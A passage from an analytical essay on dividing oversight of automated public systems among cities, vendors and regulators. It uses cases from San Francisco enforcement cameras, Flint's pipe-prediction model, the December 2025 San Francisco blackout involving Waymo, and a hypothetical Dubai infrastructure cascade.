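| Preparing evidence | Vendor's system, then contractor and DOT review | LA Metro, with the vendor's system | Vendor's system |
| Deciding on a ticket | DOT | City of Los Angeles | SFMTA parking officer |
| Receiving the fines | Fund that the MTA can use | LA Metro up to its costs, then the city | SFMTA, which uses them to run the system |

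The SFMTA's (2025) request for proposals, prepared a year earlier, describes the checking in much more detail, though negotiators may have changed its terms since. It addresses mapping errors like New York's. San Francisco has more than 75 miles of transit lanes and more than 3,400 bus stops, and both keep changing. The request requires the contractor to map them and audit the map twice a year, and requires the system to record who made each change and when.

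Responsibility for routine updates is less settled. The request leaves the contractor and the agency to agree on a method, so either the contractor or the agency's staff might make the updates. If roadworks moved a bus stop for three weeks, both the move and the return could happen between two audits.

The contractor must first run the system on two buses, and the agency may end the contract if the results are unsatisfactory. This pilot is a sensible test of the cameras, but it covers little of the map. The contractor has 30 days after the agency accepts the pilot to map the first seven routes, and 180 days from deployment to map the others. An error on one of those routes would have to be found later, perhaps when a driver received a warning.

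Parking officers would approve or reject every case. Two officers now issue about 20 citations a day, and the SFMTA expects the same two to issue around 100 with the new system. If each officer spent a seven-hour shift only on reviews, they would have about eight minutes for each citation, minus the time spent on cases they reject. That should be enough to watch a 15-second video and check an address.

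Under the terms proposed for San Francisco, supervisors would recheck only the cases that officers reject. A supervisor would normally have five days to send a rejected case to a different officer, while approved cases would go straight to the company that processes citations. The extra check could therefore restore a wrongly rejected ticket. It would miss wrong approvals, which were the known errors in New York. Supervisors could catch some of those by also checking a small random sample of approved cases.

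The request also limits *false positives*, cases that do not meet the criteria for a violation, to 2 per cent, and the agency receives a credit if the contractor misses this target. That is much stricter than the 8 per cent in the Los Angeles trial, although that trial was five years ago. However, the contractor monitors and reports its own rate, and the definition does not specify who decides that a case is invalid. If the count relies on officers' rejections, a wrong ticket that an officer approves will be counted as valid, which lowers the contractor's reported rate.

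The SFMTA preferred to have one company install, maintain and update the system because the technology is proprietary and a city that negotiates support separately tends to have less leverage. The agency's own mechanics could still replace a failed camera with a spare. The request allows live video to be used to check a camera's position at installation and after later adjustments. A check like that on the forty-junction corridor would have revealed the strip of grass.

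### Flint: a model that advised on where to dig

After lead contaminated Flint's water, the city had to replace thousands of *service lines*, the pipes that connect homes to the water main. City records often gave the wrong material or none, so crews usually had to dig to find out what a pipe was made of.

*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a statistical model that estimated the probability that each home had a hazardous pipe. It used property details such as age and location, along with the old records and the results of earlier digs. Each new excavation added a confirmed result, which improved the model's estimates for other homes. The researchers recommended homes to officials, but people decided where the crews went.

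*How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Madrigal, 2019), an investigation for *The Atlantic*, reports that by the end of 2017 crews had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70 per cent. In 2018 the engineering company AECOM took over management of the programme and did not use the model's predictions. Crews excavated 10,531 properties that year and found lead pipes at 1,567, or about 15 per cent.

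There was another change besides the contractor's decision. Under pressure from residents, Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews to work in every part of the city and dig at every house on the blocks they chose. There was a reasonable case for this, because officials had already wrongly assured Flint residents that their water was safe, and a low probability from a computer model is less reassuring than seeing a copper pipe. But digging at every house on a block was bound to lower the share of digs that found lead, whichever company managed the work.

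Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Crews had already replaced pipes at more than 6,000 homes, many of them among the most likely to have lead pipes, so the remaining homes were on average less likely to have them. The counts for the two periods may also include slightly different things, because Flint was replacing galvanised steel pipes as well as lead ones.

These explanations probably don't account for the whole fall. Madrigal found that, in 2018, nearly every house excavated in one ward still had lead, but very few did in another, where crews dug far more often. The city had therefore not run out of homes likely to have lead, and better targeting would have found more of it with the same number of digs. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the fall came from dropping the model and how much from the mayor's policy.

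The city had someone to set objectives, and the contractor had the results of each dig, but monitoring of performance was weak. A rate of 15 per cent is hard to interpret without an estimate of what crews should have found, and that estimate came from the model. Once the programme stopped using the model's predictions, the people choosing the digs no longer compared results with that estimate as part of their work. The university team could still make predictions but had no authority over the crews.

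The model came back into use because of a lawsuit. Residents and advocacy groups had won a settlement in 2017 that required Flint to replace lead pipes. In March 2019 the parties changed the settlement so that the city had to give priority to homes where the model predicted lead or galvanised steel. After that, the city and its contractor risked a return to court if they ignored the predictions.

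## Can one responsible deployer oversee the whole chain?

Flint's residents could hold the city to its settlement without first working out how much the engineering company and the mayor had each contributed to the trouble. A *single-deployer rule* is similarly simple because it makes the body that uses an AI system answerable for overseeing it, even when other organisations do much of the work. Article 26 of the AI Act is close to such a rule, although the provider also has duties and nothing rules out a second deployer.

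### The case for naming one body

A pedestrian cannot tell which companies made the camera, wrote the timing software and did the repairs. If the transport agency is responsible for all three, the pedestrian has one office to complain to, and the agency has to find which supplier was at fault. Otherwise each company can pass the complaint to the next. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, calls this a "nobody's fault" environment.

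Naming someone in advance also makes failures easier to correct. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) proposes appointing specific people to watch over an organisation's structure, so that next time "we will know whom to blame". He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. The commission found that "information was not shared", which left reformers with little idea whose job to change. An inquiry into the corridor that found only that "the count was not checked" would be just as unhelpful. A rule that names a whole transport agency only partly meets Thompson's proposal, because he wants named individuals.

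A public body may also be unable to hand its duty to a supplier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided a case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, had been near the cameras in December 2017 and March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and a lower court had dismissed his claim, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R Bridges v CC South Wales ors Press Summary* (2022). He argued, among other things, that the police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their decisions affect equality.

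The manufacturer would not disclose the details an expert needed to test the software for racial or gender bias. The judges found this secrecy understandable but still ruled against the police, who had never checked for bias themselves or obtained an independent test. *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* treats the duty to check for bias as non-delegable and continuing. An authority that lacks the material it needs must acquire it. The Law Gazette reported that the police had failed in this duty both before and while using the technology.

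In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see the case as a decision about whether the government or the person affected must test a government's algorithm. Putting that burden on the police was reasonable, since someone who has walked past a camera cannot test the algorithm. The equality duty would not require a British city to check the aim of every camera. But it does cover age and disability, so if a city's detector missed wheelchair users, the city could not simply reply that vendor B keeps its test results secret.

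Regulators and courts have reached similar conclusions under data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that using another company's platform does not free a controller from its obligations (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023, *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*). The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026).

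The last argument is that a rule naming the city gives the duty to the only party that can make demands of all three companies on the corridor. No one else has a contract with all of them.

### Many hands, and how far each can see

Thompson's earlier work is also the starting point for the case against. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility.

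In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) holds people responsible to the extent that they caused an outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, although the phrase "many hands" can suggest that nobody is to blame. On the corridor, the technician helped to cause the short crossing time but did not know how many people usually cross there. Whoever wrote a maintenance contract with no detection test also helped to cause it. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for that person, because Thompson argued in 2014 that competent officials should anticipate common types of fault, and a camera that points the wrong way after a repair is surely one.

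Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. As Cobbe and colleagues recount, she argued that software is usually written by groups and often includes components made by others. Software companies also claimed ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what they did, leaving what she called a "vacuum" of accountability.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has since grown. Many AI products now depend on a chain of organisations, each of which controls its own part while data flows between them. Usually no organisation controls the whole chain. Each knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones after those, but may know nothing about the rest. The researchers call this limit the *accountability horizon*.

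Their argument is mainly about AI that companies rent over the internet, where a customer may not know whose model it is using. The corridor is simpler in that respect, because the city hired all three companies. But each company still has only part of the information, and even the city might not find out if vendor B built its detector on another company's model.

A city that wants to know who works on its signals will have to keep its own list, because public records would not help much. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map links among about 9,700 organisations. The map starts from 36 developers of large AI models, and public documents leave out private deals, so it is unlikely to include a city's camera repair contract.

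Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation using AI may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential, or may not know about the risk either. The risk may also come from how the parts interact, and so appear only when they are used together. The corridor's fault is of this third kind. Vendor B's detector correctly reports that nobody is standing on the grass, and vendor A's software responds correctly to a count of zero. A test of either product alone could miss the problem.

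The researchers conclude that putting the whole burden on one organisation can make it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. Their paper, which Microsoft funded, is mostly about AI agents in finance, data processing and online platforms. They note that regulators tend to rely on testing and certification for AI that controls physical processes, so parts of the argument fit traffic signals less well.

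*No One to Blame* (2026), which classifies the reasons why nobody ends up accountable for AI, distinguishes confusion inside an organisation from gaps between organisations. The corridor has both problems. If the procurement office and the transport agency belong to one municipality, a single-deployer rule deals well with the confusion between them, because the municipality cannot defend itself by saying that responsibility was split between its own departments. The rule does less about the gap between vendor B and the repair firm, neither of which is the deployer.

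### What the transport agency has, and what it lacks

To oversee anything, a person needs the authority to act, the right information, enough competence to interpret it, and time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of similar conditions. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to someone. Oversight may also be spread across several people and organisations, and the researchers think effective oversight often requires this.

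The table applies the four needs to the corridor, assuming that the transport agency employs its own traffic engineers.

| Task | Authority | Information | Competence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives and limits | Agency | Agency, using vendor A's manual | Agency | Agency |
| Watching performance | Agency | Split between the agency, vendor A and the contractor | Agency for traffic, vendor B for detection | Control room has little |
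| Overriding or stopping | Agency | Agency, once it knows of a fault | Agency | Agency, when an operator is on duty |
| Approving updates | Procurement office, if the contract allows a refusal | Vendors | Mostly vendors | Nobody has set any aside |
| Maintaining sensors | Contractor, within its contract | Contractor knows the camera is new, agency has the usual counts | Contractor for equipment, vendor B for detection | Contractor, for work the city pays for |
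| Keeping logs | Each organisation, for its own records | Split between all of them | All | Little needed |
| Reporting incidents | Agency and vendors | Whoever hears first, often the police | Agency and vendors | Depends on who is on duty |
| Answering residents | Agency | Switchboard has the complaint, agency has the logs | Agency | Switchboard can take a call but not investigate |

The agency is a sensible choice of deployer because it has the authority for most of these tasks. No company could replace it, because none can decide how long pedestrians should wait or send an operator to switch off the adaptive timing. The agency lacks authority only over updates and the contractor's duties, which both depend on contracts that the procurement office holds.

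A bigger problem is that the agency doesn't know the contractor has replaced the camera. If it did, it would have reason to suspect a count of zero. *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) describes a similar difficulty on a corridor like Dubai's E11 road, where vendors run subsystems that no single deployer can see from end to end. It also says that the Act does not specify how a signal vendor, a procurement agency and a maintenance contractor should divide oversight. That is largely right about the agency and the contractor, though the Act does divide some work between provider and deployer. The paper is based on documents and an invented scenario, so it does not measure how often operators miss faults because they lack this kind of information.

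More information would not help an operator who has no time to look at it. Gaube and colleagues separate *real-time* oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs as they appear, from *systemic* oversight, in which someone looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system. (Their third layer, *compliance* oversight, enforces laws and contracts.) Control room operators do real-time oversight, and to them each cycle with nobody waiting looks normal. The fault becomes obvious only when someone compares this week's counts with last week's, and nobody on the corridor has that job. An engineer could make that comparison for all forty junctions in perhaps an hour a week, which would probably be more useful than asking the operators to concentrate harder.

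The agency may also have a reason not to monitor the system closely. Reed and colleagues argue that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against the organisation, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. Article 26 could discourage monitoring in this way, because an agency that never compares the counts may never have the "reason" that triggers its duty to suspend the system. The separate duty to monitor limits this problem only to the extent that the vendor's instructions call for monitoring.

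### When the blame reaches the operator

Suppose a driver kills a slow walker at the crossing. An investigator could truthfully write that the operator on duty had the pedestrian count and the camera picture in the same room and did nothing. That account would leave out the 39 other junctions, the separate screens and the repair that nobody had mentioned.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame when the technology fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, was facing possible criminal charges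 when Elish wrote.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 more closely resembles the corridor case. Two days before the accident, a worker had left valves closed after a routine test, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. When the main cooling failed, the backup water could not get through. A relief valve also jammed open. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level, misjudged what was happening and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

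Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to blaming only them, because others had designed the control room and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish chose the cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often operators are unfairly blamed. But in both the plant and the invented corridor, maintenance work had changed the system in a way that staff in the control room could not see.

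A single-deployer rule could protect the operator or leave them worse off. It helps the operator if a regulator pursues the agency and asks why one person had to watch forty junctions. Article 26 gives grounds for asking, because it requires the agency to support its overseers properly. But the agency also has to assign particular people to oversight, and under pressure it may be tempted to blame one of them. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

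Blaming the person at the top can be just as unhelpful. Thompson observes that a leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the search for others responsible often ends early. The head of the transport agency could apologise for the death and leave the maintenance contract unchanged.

### Does the deployer need replacing, or stronger rights?

These criticisms show that one deployer cannot do all the oversight on the corridor, but it may still be responsible for it. A builder who hires an electrician can be responsible to the homeowner for the wiring without knowing how to wire a house, as long as the builder can inspect the work and withhold payment. Similarly, Reed and colleagues want regulation to recognise the part that developers and integrators play in creating risks, but would keep the organisation that uses the AI as the "primary responsible actor".

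On the corridor, the agency would need a few rights that it does not have:

- The contractor tells the control room about every camera replacement and sends the result of a test from the kerb.
- Vendor B discloses the known weaknesses of its detector.
- Both vendors give notice of updates, and the agency can test or refuse them.
- The agency can have the maintenance contract changed when it finds a gap, even though the procurement office holds it.

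The agency could reasonably take responsibility for the crossing if it had these rights and an engineer to review the counts, but otherwise the rule would mostly determine who gets blamed.

Whether a city can obtain such rights depends on its bargaining power. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a large AI provider needs each customer much less than the customer needs it, so it can offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A city has more power over a local repair firm, so the right to be told about camera replacements is probably both the easiest to get and the most useful in this case. Information about vendor B's model could be much harder to obtain.

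The *Bridges* judgment suggests that if a supplier refuses to provide information, an authority should get it another way or go without the technology. Going without may be realistic for traffic signals, because junctions can run on stored timing plans. Drivers would wait longer, but having that option would give the agency a credible threat in negotiations.

Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the draft AI Act because a customer that used an AI service for a new purpose could become responsible for how someone else had trained and tested the model. The customer could not meet those duties, while the company that built the model might have none, and contracts could not easily solve this problem. The handover duties in the amended Article 25 address part of this criticism, at least where the original system was already high-risk.

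The objection is strongest where nobody has the knowledge the deployer needs. Vendors A and B cannot disclose a danger that neither has noticed, and the danger may appear only when their products work together. The agency can require a joint test before the signals go live, but it needs someone who can design one. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, makes the broader point that most proposed rules assume somebody has the power to control the system. If nobody does, naming a deployer still gives the resident an office to complain to, but it will not help that office find the fault.

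### Three ways a task goes undone

After an accident, "nobody checked" can describe three different failures.

Nobody was assigned the kerbside test after a camera replacement. The same may be true of the check of New York's map and warning dates, though this is unclear from the public record. Better contracts can easily assign such tasks, but the difficulty is thinking of them before the city signs. A single-deployer rule helps by making the deployer responsible for any task the contracts overlook. But the task will still not get done if the agency has not noticed it.

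Two parties could each leave the task of catching faulty pedestrian counts to the other. Suppose vendor B's contract includes "monitoring of detection" and the agency's procedures include "monitoring of junctions". Vendor B's engineers might assume that the control room will notice a strange count, while the control room assumes that vendor B would have raised an alarm. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they worked through a hiring system on paper. It had two official overseers, and each could easily have left responsibility to the other.

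Adding a third overseer would probably make this worse. The solution is to assign each check to one party and specify what the other should do if it hears nothing. These terms can be written into contracts, but the contracts have to match. If the maintenance contract assigns vendor B to confirm the detection zone after a repair, vendor B's own contract has to include that duty too, because vendor B never signed the maintenance contract. Of the parties on the corridor, only the procurement office can compare all three contracts.

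The control room operator was clearly responsible for watching the junctions but had no realistic chance of noticing this fault. The city can fix part of such a failure through contracts, either by requiring the missing information or access, such as an alert whenever the contractor replaces a camera, or by paying a supplier to do the work instead. Contracts cannot give the city's own staff more hours or a traffic engineer's training, which the city has to fund from its own budget.

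One of these failures can turn into the other. If the city responds to the accident by adding "check pedestrian detection daily" to the operator's duties, someone is finally responsible for the task. But at two minutes for each of the forty junctions, the check would take an hour and twenty minutes a day. Unless the agency also changes the shift, the operator will not be able to do it, and the next investigator will find the operator listed as responsible.

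## Who oversees separately run systems that affect each other?

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left traffic signals dark across San Francisco, and driverless taxis stopped in the streets. The city ran the signals, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) ran the substation, and the technology company Waymo ran the taxis. On the forty-junction corridor, the city could close many of the gaps by rewriting its contracts with the companies it had hired. San Francisco could not do this with Waymo because it had not hired the company.

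### The San Francisco blackout

The main events of the day were these:

- 1.04 pm: An electrical arc started a fire in PG&E's Mission substation. Automatic protection cleared the fault within 60 milliseconds, as designed, and about 14,000 customers suffered a lasting power cut, according to Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an engineering report that PG&E commissioned.
- 2 to 3 pm: PG&E notified the fire department at 2.30 pm by its own account, which ABC7 San Francisco's *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability* reports. A fire department spokesman told KQED that crews had responded shortly after 2 pm. The city's emergency managers heard nothing from PG&E for two hours, according to Local News Matters. Just before 3 pm, about 30 per cent of the city had no power.
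- 5.46 pm: Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. He kept sending locations for three hours, according to Mass Transit (2026), a trade magazine.
- 6 pm: Firefighters had put out the substation fire. PG&E's crews could enter half an hour later.
- Evening: Waymo suspended its service.
- 9 pm: The mayor asked people to stay off the roads and promised more officers at junctions, as CBS News (2025) reported.
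- About 2 am on Sunday: PG&E had restored power to roughly 80 per cent of the affected customers. The rest waited up to three days.

The outage cut power to 14,000 customers at first and to more than 120,000 at its peak. Most of the increase probably happened because PG&E shut off the supply at the substation to protect firefighters and its own staff. Many signals may therefore have gone dark because of a sensible safety decision by people who had no role in managing traffic.

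Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as the city told human drivers to do. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can safely proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

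In March 2026 Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may be plenty when few cars need help, but in a blackout hundreds need it at once. An outside expert told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure", not a software flaw. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks also failed, though Waymo attributes the trouble to the backlog of help requests.

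Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, so some probably stopped more than once, although some accounts give the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and first responders moved at least two of those. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

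Nobody knows how much the cars slowed the emergency response overall. In comments that SFMTA filed, the city's agencies told the state utilities commission that their records could not provide a comprehensive view. Waymo argues that the outage and the dark signals were the main causes of the gridlock. That is plausible with so many junctions out, but Waymo held most of the evidence about how much its cars contributed. Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) that in January the company gave the commission neither a count of stalled cars nor a timeline.

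| Body | What it controlled | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E | Cutting and restoring power; warning others | Any control over signals or cars |
| City agencies | Firefighters, police and parking officers; the signals, when they had power | A way to stop or redirect Waymo's fleet |
| Waymo | Its cars, its remote staff and the decision to suspend service | Any control over the signals or the power supply |
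| State regulators | Permission for driverless cars to operate, and on what terms | A role in directing the response that afternoon |

The California Public Utilities Commission came closest to having authority over the whole event, because it regulates both PG&E and the deployment of driverless taxis. But it exercises that authority through permits, orders and hearings, which take weeks or months.

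City staff could do more about the signals. SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times*, which appears to describe this outage, reports that signal technicians used generators to restore power at several difficult junctions and stayed to watch them. Working signals would have helped driverless cars as much as other road users.

### What changed after the blackout

Waymo updated its software to give cars information about regional outages, so that they need less confirmation at dark signals. It also trained more hotline staff and changed how it ranks urgent problems. But at a city hearing in March, its representatives would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more staff for emergencies. The fire department and emergency managers wanted to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit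 to that at the hearing.

PG&E's failures also involved software. The utility uses algorithms to estimate when power will return, and its chief executive told supervisors that the algorithms had relied on limited data. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called the AI-driven estimates "not functional" in a press release carried by Richmond Sunset News (2026). Households need accurate estimates, and so does anyone deciding whether to withdraw a fleet of taxis or how many officers to keep at junctions overnight.

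The fire investigation found a common kind of maintenance problem. Exponent concluded that an insulating board had probably failed, likely with help from moisture and dirt. Photographs from early November showed damage to the board. PG&E replaced the circuit breaker in front of it that month, but the board was still there on 20 December. A heater meant to keep the cubicle dry was probably off because it was designed to run only when both breakers in the cell were open, and one was closed. As of May 2026, Exponent had not yet reported on the underlying causes.

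The most specific new rule comes from AB 1777, a 2024 California law that predates the blackout. Since 1 July 2026, it has required driverless car companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. This would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but the operator who answers still has to be able to move the car. Days after the requirement took effect, Waymo cars were part of severe gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor asked California for statewide standards on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

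The state still decides where Waymo can operate. In August the utilities commission let it expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from California's freeways after incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Although the ban was unrelated to the blackout, it shows that the department can stop part of the service, while the mayor could only send texts about it.

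### A hypothetical cascade in Dubai

Butt and colleagues constructed a hypothetical case in which three systems keep adjusting to what the others are doing, which Waymo's stuck cars did not do. The case is set on Dubai's E11 road and involves traffic signals under the Roads and Transport Authority, electricity distribution under the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), and enforcement cameras under Dubai Police.

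On a July afternoon above 48°C, a planned metro closure sends about 15,000 commuters onto the road just as a cable develops a fault at a substation. Events then unfold roughly as follows:

1. After five minutes, DEWA's software cuts power to equipment that it classifies as able to wait. This includes some traffic signal controllers.
2. After ten minutes, signals on the southern stretch are working in a degraded mode. The signal software does not know why and treats the change as a shift in demand.
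3. After fifteen minutes, the software has given the main road longer green lights. Congestion spills into side streets and residential areas.
4. After twenty-five minutes, police cameras are recording many more minor offences on those streets, such as stopping over the line. Their software queues fines.
5. After an hour, a resident receives a fine for an offence that the disruption helped to cause.

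The affected streets serve Al Quoz Industrial Second, where 128,000 people live, most of them in collective labour housing. Longer journeys also keep outdoor workers in extreme heat. Each control room monitors only its own system, so traffic staff see a congested road, DEWA staff see an unstable local grid, and the police see what looks like a real increase in offences.

Butt and colleagues do not claim that any of this has happened. They assume that all three systems are one step more automated than they are today, and several of the links between them are assumptions as well:

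| Link | What public sources document | What the scenario assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power to signals | DEWA uses AI to control gas turbines and manages demand through tariffs | Software cuts local loads automatically and treats signal controllers as deferrable |
| Signals to traffic | Adaptive control, with a target of about 300 junctions | The software receives no information about power cuts and favours the main road |
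| Traffic to fines | More than 300,000 cameras; staff verify offences before issuing fines | Staff check less, and nobody connects the extra offences with the signals |
| Traffic back to power | No such effect | Congestion increases demand on the grid |

The outcome depends on the first assumption, because without it the signals keep their power. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that no public source shows DEWA classifying signals this way. An electricity company would also have good reason not to, since signals use so little power that cutting them off would save little and create an obvious danger.

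The last link is weaker still, because Butt and colleagues attribute the extra demand to idling vehicles, and a petrol car stuck in traffic takes no power from the grid. They also suggest that congestion might move onto roads where DEWA later wants to cut power. Without at least one of these effects, the scenario would still harm the resident who was fined, but it would not make itself worse.

### How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

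Butt and colleagues draw on STAMP, an approach that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson presents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. In her view, an accident can happen even when every part works to specification, if nobody controls how the parts affect one another. She therefore asks which limits on the system's behaviour someone should have enforced, whereas a traditional investigation looks for the part that broke and follows the chain of events from there.

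In this approach, a controller can be a person, software or an organisation. It gives instructions, receives feedback, and acts on its picture of the thing it controls. If that picture is wrong, an instruction that seems reasonable can be dangerous.

In the Dubai scenario, DEWA's software represents a signal controller only as an electrical load, and the signal software models traffic without the power supply. The missing limit is easy to state: nobody should cut power to signals on a busy road without clearing it with the traffic control room. But DEWA isn't responsible for traffic, and the traffic authority cannot control the grid, so neither would naturally write that rule.

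Most of this analysis also applies to the real case in San Francisco. The substation's protection worked, the deliberate power cut protected firefighters, and the cars requested help as Waymo had designed them to. The control that failed was the link between the cars and the remote operators, who could not answer fast enough. Waymo's update gives the cars information about outages, but it does less to help a dispatcher who needs to clear a particular street.

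The EU AI Act also divides legal responsibility by system. Each provider must manage the risks of its own system, and each deployer must oversee the system it uses. Butt and colleagues find no duty on one deployer to warn another before its system changes the other's operating conditions. They use the Act's rules only as a test case, since the Act would not normally apply to systems in Dubai. Under those rules, all three operators could plausibly be compliant and the resident could still be fined. The resident also could not demand an explanation of the two infrastructure systems, because the Act exempts them from that duty.

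The three authorities also disagree about priorities, and better software on each side would not settle that disagreement. DEWA may put the cooling of many homes at risk if it restores the signals, and everyone's journey may take longer if the traffic authority spreads congestion more evenly.

### The three-layer proposal

Butt and colleagues propose AgentGov-SC, a framework of 25 measures in three layers. The *agent layer* covers each system separately, for example by checking that it stays within approved limits. The *orchestration layer* covers how systems affect one another and contains 12 of the measures. The *city layer* deals with residents.

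Six measures do most of the work in the scenario.

The first is a map of permitted interactions, which the authorities draw up before the systems go live. It records which systems may exchange signals and data, which depend on each other for safety, and what they must never do together. The map would mark the signal controllers as safety-critical, so DEWA's software could not cut their power without clearance.

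The second is joint detection, in which someone compares warnings from all the systems and looks for a common cause. A power cut, unusual signal timings and a jump in fines might each look minor to the authority that handles it, but together they suggest a single event.

The third is joint escalation, in which agreed triggers bring decision-makers from the three authorities together with the same information. Dubai already has some of the necessary institutions. A committee of nine government bodies supervises the camera programme, and the traffic authority and police run a joint incident unit across 17 corridors. But the camera committee meets quarterly to set policy, and the city's crisis committee acts in declared emergencies, so neither covers a 90-minute disruption on an ordinary afternoon.

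The other three measures apply mostly afterwards. Shared audit trails record what each system sent or did to the others, including systems from different vendors. Attribution across agencies uses those records to work out how much each contributed, and the result updates the map. Residents get one route for contesting an outcome that several systems may have produced, so the driver with the fine would not have to approach the police, the traffic authority and DEWA separately.

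Under the framework, fewer measures apply to systems that can do less damage. Agencies coordinate fully when a system both controls infrastructure whose failure endangers people or essential services and creates dependencies between organisations. In a second hypothetical case, a grid controller detects a small voltage fluctuation at night and an operator approves its suggestion. Only three measures apply, and no other agency has to act.

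The map is the most useful part of this because, if it worked, there would be no cascade to detect and no fine to contest. The scenario shows this unintentionally. In Butt and colleagues' step-by-step account, the map blocks the power cut after five minutes, yet the signals still degrade at the next step and the later measures come into play. That makes sense only if someone approved the cut or the signals were missing from the map.

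Joint escalation gives the three authorities the same facts, but it leaves open the hardest problem, which is who chooses between the grid and the traffic. Butt and colleagues invoke two of the framework's rules for resolving conflicts at this point, one on how much data to log and the other on reporting deadlines. Neither covers whether to restore power to the signals. A city would need to name, in advance, a person or body with the authority to decide that.

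### When one event has three reporting deadlines

Operators may also have to report the same event under several laws. In the EU, the cybersecurity directive NIS2 sets a first deadline of 24 hours, and the GDPR allows 72 hours. The AI Act allows two, ten or fifteen days, depending on the type of serious incident.

An organisation can meet all of these deadlines by working to the shortest. Butt and colleagues recommend this, along with parallel notices to the different regulators and one shared record of the facts. The shared record would probably help more than the common deadline, because it would stop three authorities from sending regulators three incompatible accounts.

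The laws also differ in what they cover and what evidence they require. NIS2 covers the security of networks and information systems, the GDPR deadline applies to breaches of personal data, and the AI Act concerns serious harm linked to an AI system. Butt and colleagues concede that following the strictest deadline doesn't reconcile these differences or settle which organisation is responsible. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single reporting point, which would simplify the paperwork but not the underlying duties.

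The Dubai cascade might not start any deadline. Every system reports normal operation, and DEWA's staff might see no cybersecurity incident because its software followed its own settings. An unfair fine is not by itself a data breach. The cascade may not count as a serious incident under the AI Act either, unless someone is seriously hurt or the disruption is irreversible.

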